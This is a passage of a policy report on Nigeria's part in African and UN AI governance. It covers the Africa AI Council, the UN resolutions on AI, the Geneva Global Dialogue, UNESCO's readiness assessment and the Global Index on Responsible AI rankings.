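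The Africa AI Council has produced few visible results so far. It first met in January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026), and first met in person in March, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decision. The council does not appear to have published any recommendations.

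On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance started another body, the AI Leaders Collective. It aims to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). It is unclear whether the collective will work with the council or in parallel to it.

### Proposals for AI safety in Africa

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, from the American think tank Brookings, sets out a regional agenda for the council. "Capacity" here means skilled researchers, evidence about how AI affects people locally, platforms and methods for testing models, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

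African specialists tend to focus first on harms that are already visible. In the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, researchers prioritise protecting elections from deepfakes and misinformation, and addressing AI-assisted abuse of women. At a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described a different failure, in which AI makes Africa dependent and takes its data while the profits go elsewhere.

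The two approaches need much the same people and tools. A team that can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa could also test how easily it produces election propaganda in Hausa. African countries can run such tests without building frontier models, and foreign developers are unlikely to run them well. A shared centre would make sense because few African governments could staff their own. The AU proposed a centre of excellence on AI safety in 2024, and Nigeria could use its language data and its seat on the Africa AI Council to press for one.

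### Nigeria's claim to lead

In July 2026 Tijani became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, an ITU body of more than 40 leaders from government and business. In *Honourable Minister, Dr. 'Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission*, Nigeria's Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy presents this as a sign of the country's "growing leadership". But Africa has eight seats on the commission, and the African co-chair is Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*).

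Rwanda has the strongest claim to diplomatic leadership on AI in Africa. Its president, Paul Kagame, chairs Smart Africa's board, and his government hosted the Kigali summit. Rwanda also had an AI policy well before Nigeria did.

Kenya leads on safety through its place in the network of AI safety institutes. Egypt had a national strategy as early as 2021 but has no minister on the Africa AI Council. Ethiopia may now have more influence within the AU than any of them. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, became the AU's champion for AI in February 2026, and its foreign minister chaired the April meeting of the Peace and Security Council.

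Nigeria's case rests on its size and its AI industry. The AU strategy reproduces a Kenyan research centre's count of organisations working on AI, in which Nigeria ranks second in Africa with 456, behind South Africa with 726 and ahead of Egypt with 246. Nigeria also has N-ATLAS. These are good reasons for other governments to want Nigeria involved, but it has not yet chaired or hosted a major African AI initiative.

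### West Africa

Nigeria has a better chance of leading in its own region. In January 2026 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) decided to develop an AI governance framework. Nigeria is by far the bloc's most populous member and hosts its headquarters in Abuja. An ECOWAS official contributed to the AU's strategy, so the bloc has some experience to draw on.

East Africa seems to be further along. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft strategy was before the Community's ministers in November. ECOWAS does not appear to have published a draft, which leaves Nigeria time to propose its own text.

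In November 2025 Nigeria made a bilateral agreement with Sierra Leone to cooperate on adapting AI models to local needs. Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, is closely related to Nigerian Pidgin, so some data and methods could serve both countries.

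## The United Nations and UNESCO

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI. The United States led one and China led the other, and Nigeria co-sponsored both.

### Two resolutions from rival powers

| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A/78/L.49 | A/78/L.86 |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Nigeria's support | Joined after the draft came out | Named on the draft |
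| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | AI capacity in developing countries |
| Risk | Test systems before use; stop using those that cannot comply with human rights law | Shares the aim of safe AI, with little on how to reach it |
| Development | Help poorer countries with access and skills | Training, joint laboratories, finance, and technology transfer on agreed terms |

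The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the library record of the American draft, lists 55 original sponsors. Nigeria was not among them but joined later, as did China and more than 60 other countries. The Chinese draft, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists 28 sponsors, half of them African, including Nigeria.

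The two texts overlap a good deal. Both leave out military AI, and the Chinese draft reaffirms the American resolution and repeats its phrase about "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The main difference is that the American text would have governments do more on rules, testing and human rights, while the Chinese text would have richer countries do more to share what they have.

Two points in the Chinese text suit Nigeria particularly well. Under the first, governments should take account of many languages in the data used to train large language models, as Nigeria has tried to do with N-ATLAS. Under the second, they should provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The draft does not accuse any country by name, but China has long objected to American limits on chip exports, and Nigeria, which imports all its advanced chips, has its own reasons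 to want open trade in them.

Nigeria supported both resolutions, so it did not take a side between the United States and China. It had little need to choose, since China sponsored the US resolution and the Assembly adopted both by consensus. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both drafts.

Nigeria backed the Chinese draft at an earlier stage than the American one, and Kenya did the reverse. Nigeria's timing fits the emphasis on development that Tijani brought to Bletchley, but it is weak evidence of a preference, because it may only reflect when diplomats in New York received their instructions. Neither list of sponsors shows who wrote the texts. The American resolution had more than 120 sponsors, so most can have had little to do with its wording.

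### From the Global Digital Compact to a panel and a dialogue

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. African governments had prepared for the talks with an African Digital Compact. World leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern AI. They also asked the UN secretary-general for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries.

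The Compact left the design of the two bodies to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Scientific Panel reviews the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The Dialogue is not a regulator and cannot make binding rules, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out.

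The UN launched both bodies in New York in September 2025. BusinessDay reported that a Nigerian, Oluwaseun Dania, used the occasion to present the National AI Strategy and its target of adding $15 billion to the country's GDP. Dania runs a company, Alpha-Geek Technologies, and the newspaper mentions no government post.

### Rita Orji's seat on the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Rita Orji under Nigeria. She is a professor of computer science at Dalhousie University in Canada, where she works on human-centred and equitable AI. IDRC, a Canadian development research agency, counts her and Yoshua Bengio as the Panel's two Canadians in *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*.

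Members do not represent states, so the two labels matter less than they seem to. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government, company or institution. The country beside each name helps the UN show that it has chosen members from every region.

The UN lists Orji as a Nigerian national on the Panel, but Nigeria does not have a seat, and its government cannot instruct or replace her. By contrast, governments nominated the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, including Ajala. Bengio, who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

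Orji's career abroad is not unusual among the eight Africans on the list. The member from Senegal works at Princeton and the member from Egypt at ETH Zürich. Members who work abroad may know their home countries well, but their presence on the list is little evidence of research capacity there. Uganda's member, by contrast, heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Kampala.

### Nigeria at the Geneva Dialogue

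The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Tijani spoke on the first day, on a panel with researchers and business people. The moderator, the American business lobbyist Whitney Baird, asked him how to turn plans for governing AI into measurable results. He argued for "moving away from governance principles into practical systems", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*. He said each country should look inward first and have a clear strategy for adopting AI and measuring what it governs.

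He said this requires officials with enough training to keep up with the technology. People also need good internet connections, infrastructure and the skills to build systems, he said, because a country that only consumes AI will struggle to govern it. Governments also need political leaders who understand the issue, institutions that people trust, and investment in computing and talent.

These were a minister's remarks on a panel, and no separate national statement from Nigeria seems to be on record. In the government plenary on 7 July, ministers from Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe and other African states spoke for their countries, but Nigeria did not speak. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that the chairs ended that session before everyone on the list had spoken. Delegations could also email statements, so Nigeria may have prepared one. Public accounts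 do not name the head of Nigeria's delegation, but as the minister responsible for AI, Tijani probably led it.

### What the Group of 77 wanted

Nigeria also belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Uruguay spoke for the bloc and China in Geneva. In their joint statement, the Group of 77 and China (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and set out four priorities:

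- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation, and should strengthen universities, regulators and research centres as well as provide training.
- Voluntary funding schemes should help developing countries pay for infrastructure, skills and institutions.
- The Dialogue should lead to partnerships and technical help.
- The Panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies should work together, so that evidence informs policy and policy leads to practical support.

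The Group of 77 accepted that AI should be safe, transparent and under human oversight, but said that countries need concrete support to apply such principles. It also wanted governments to keep "policy space", meaning room to choose their own rules.

This is close to Tijani's position on skills and infrastructure, but he talked mostly about what national governments should do themselves, while the bloc asked for money, technology and access to data from abroad. The difference may come from the question he was answering. A bloc with so many members will also usually settle on requests to outsiders that all of them can support.

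Other governments also emphasised capacity-building. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. ITU reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. By 2026, the priorities of governments generally were thus close to those Tijani had expressed at Bletchley.

### Statements in Nigeria's own name

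Nigeria has made formal statements on AI elsewhere in the UN. Vice-President Kashim Shettima delivered the country's national statement to the General Assembly on 24 September 2026, and NigerianEye's *AI safety, climate finance, UNSC seat… key takeaways from Nigeria’s UNGA address* (2026) put AI safety first in its headline. The speech by NITDA's director-general was part of a separate event held during the session.

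Three months earlier, the labour minister, Muhammadu Dingyadi, delivered Nigeria's statement at the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. Shok Jok reported in *ILO* that he called for AI policies that protect jobs and workers' rights. Ministers other than Tijani can therefore set out Nigeria's position on AI when the subject falls under their brief.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessment

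UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. They agreed on values such as human rights, diversity and care for the environment, and on principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. The Recommendation also covers what governments should do in areas such as education and health, and says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance.

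Countries started from very different positions, so in paragraph 49 they asked UNESCO for a way to measure how ready each one was to apply the text. The result was the readiness assessment, which has five dimensions:

- **Legal and regulatory:** AI policy, data protection, government purchasing, and ways to hold people accountable.
- **Social and cultural:** inclusion, public trust, health, culture and the environment.
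- **Scientific and educational:** research, skilled workers, and what schools and universities teach.
- **Economic:** jobs, investment and output.
- **Technological and infrastructural:** internet access, technical standards, computing power and statistics.

The method combines numerical and descriptive questions. Assessors ask, for example, whether a national AI strategy has a budget and a monitoring plan, and whether the government tells people when AI makes decisions about them in public services. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team from government, universities, companies and civil society. The assessment produces a country report and a roadmap. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) stresses that the aim is not to rank countries.

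The assessment covers a country's institutions and does not test AI models. It would not show whether Nigeria could detect a dangerous capability in a foreign chatbot, which is closer to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul.

### The assessment in Nigeria

UNESCO began its AI readiness assessment in Nigeria in 2024, with funding from the European Union. At the launch in Abuja, Tijani inaugurated a steering committee and a technical working committee, according to Arise News' *Nigeria Marks Milestone in AI Integration with UNESCO’s Readiness Assessment Methodology Launch*. The head of Nigeria's national commission for UNESCO hoped the discussions would advance the national AI strategy.

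In August 2025, participants met to validate the draft report by checking and endorsing its findings. *UN set to bolster AI operations in Nigeria* quotes a UNESCO official, Mr Fall, who called the validation "a beginning" and urged ministries, institutions and communities to carry out the recommendations. UNESCO and its partners presented the report in Abuja in June 2026.

UNESCO intends the assessment to help countries write or improve a national AI strategy, but Nigerian experts had already drafted theirs in April 2024, and the ministry published the final text a month after the validation meeting. The draft findings may have influenced late changes. Otherwise, the report can mainly affect how Nigeria carries out this strategy and writes the next one.

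NCAIR's public role was to speak for the minister, Tijani. Its national director, Ajala, read his speech at the June event and called the report "an honest assessment of where we are today". Press accounts of the launch and the presentation do not mention NITDA. NITDA staff may have sat on the committees, but the ministry, UNESCO and the EU represented the project in public.

### What the assessment found

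At the June event, the EU's representative, Ikram Tolba, said that Nigeria's bottleneck "is not vision, regulation or talent" but infrastructure and access to capital, Iyorkegh reported in *UNESCO, EU Back Nigeria’s Ethical Digital Transformation Drive*. Her diagnosis is plausible, and the government's plan for 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable would address part of the problem. But the EU finances digital infrastructure in Nigeria, and Tolba promoted that work in the same speech, so she had reason to stress infrastructure.

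She also put Nigeria's AI readiness at 47.9, but the source of the figure is unclear. UNESCO's method produces a country report without an overall score, so she may have taken the number from another index.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission said AI readiness depends on data governance, privacy and cybersecurity, according to Olorunfemi in *UNESCO, partners present AI report to strengthen ethical use*. The commission and Galaxy Backbone, the state-owned internet company, also wanted infrastructure that could store and protect national data.

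Less is public about the recommendations. Mike writes in *Nigeria Eyes African Leadership in Ethical AI as UNESCO Unveils Readiness Report* that the report should guide work on governance structures, research, AI education and safeguards. These headings are broad, and none of the press accounts gives a deadline or names an agency responsible for meeting one.

UNESCO has taught AI literacy to more than 400 civil servants in six Nigerian states, again with EU support. At the Geneva Dialogue, Kenya's minister said his country aimed to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 through a course from UNESCO and Oxford. Although Kenya's figure is a target, the gap shows that the Nigerian programme would have to train many more people to change how the state works.

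### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2026, ranks Nigeria first in Africa and 38th of 135 countries, up from 80th in the 2024 edition. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* reports that Nigeria overtook Egypt and Kenya. Tijani said the result affirmed the view that Africa should help shape how AI is regulated.

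The Global Center on AI Governance produces the index, which measures how far countries protect human rights and govern AI responsibly. For the first edition, researchers around the world collected evidence on laws, government action and the work of civil society and universities. The new edition also tests whether policies work, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, so some of the 42-place rise may come from the change in method.

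Nigeria published a national strategy between the two editions. The index credits the country's plans for AI literacy and skills, including teacher training. It also credits the protection of children's data under the Data Protection Act, an area where, in its view, many African governments do too little.

Even so, Nigeria scored only 45.93 out of 100. Its rank is relative to other countries, which often did badly. South Africa came second in Africa and 77th in the world with 29.68, according to *Africa*, a summary from the news aggregator Ground News. If that is right, Kenya and Rwanda scored even lower, although both have been more prominent than Nigeria in AI diplomacy, so the index evidently measures things other than diplomatic prominence.

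Nigeria's scores are also uneven, at 63.45 for trust and safety but only 23.65 for public service. The public service category probably covers how the government uses AI in its own work, which matters more as that use grows. At the UNESCO event, the civil service reported that it was already using an AI platform, Service-Wide GPT, across the federal government.

The index gives Nigeria credit for its strategy and data protection law and ranks it first in Africa. It still calls for a stronger framework because Nigeria has no AI statute, and a strategy alone does not give people a remedy when a system harms them.

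The index's call seems to conflict with Tolba's view that regulation is not the bottleneck. However, she supported that view with Nigeria's high mark for "ICT regulatory maturity", and such measures mostly assess telecoms regulation. Nigeria has had an independent telecoms regulator for decades but has no equivalent for AI.

Officials at the UNESCO event cited another measure, the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Nigeria rose from 141st to 72nd in three years. The index covers government policy, infrastructure and the spread of AI, according to Nigerian NewsDirect's *Nigeria's AI progress deserves credit, but real work lies ahead* (2026), so it measures whether a government can use AI more than whether it protects people from it.
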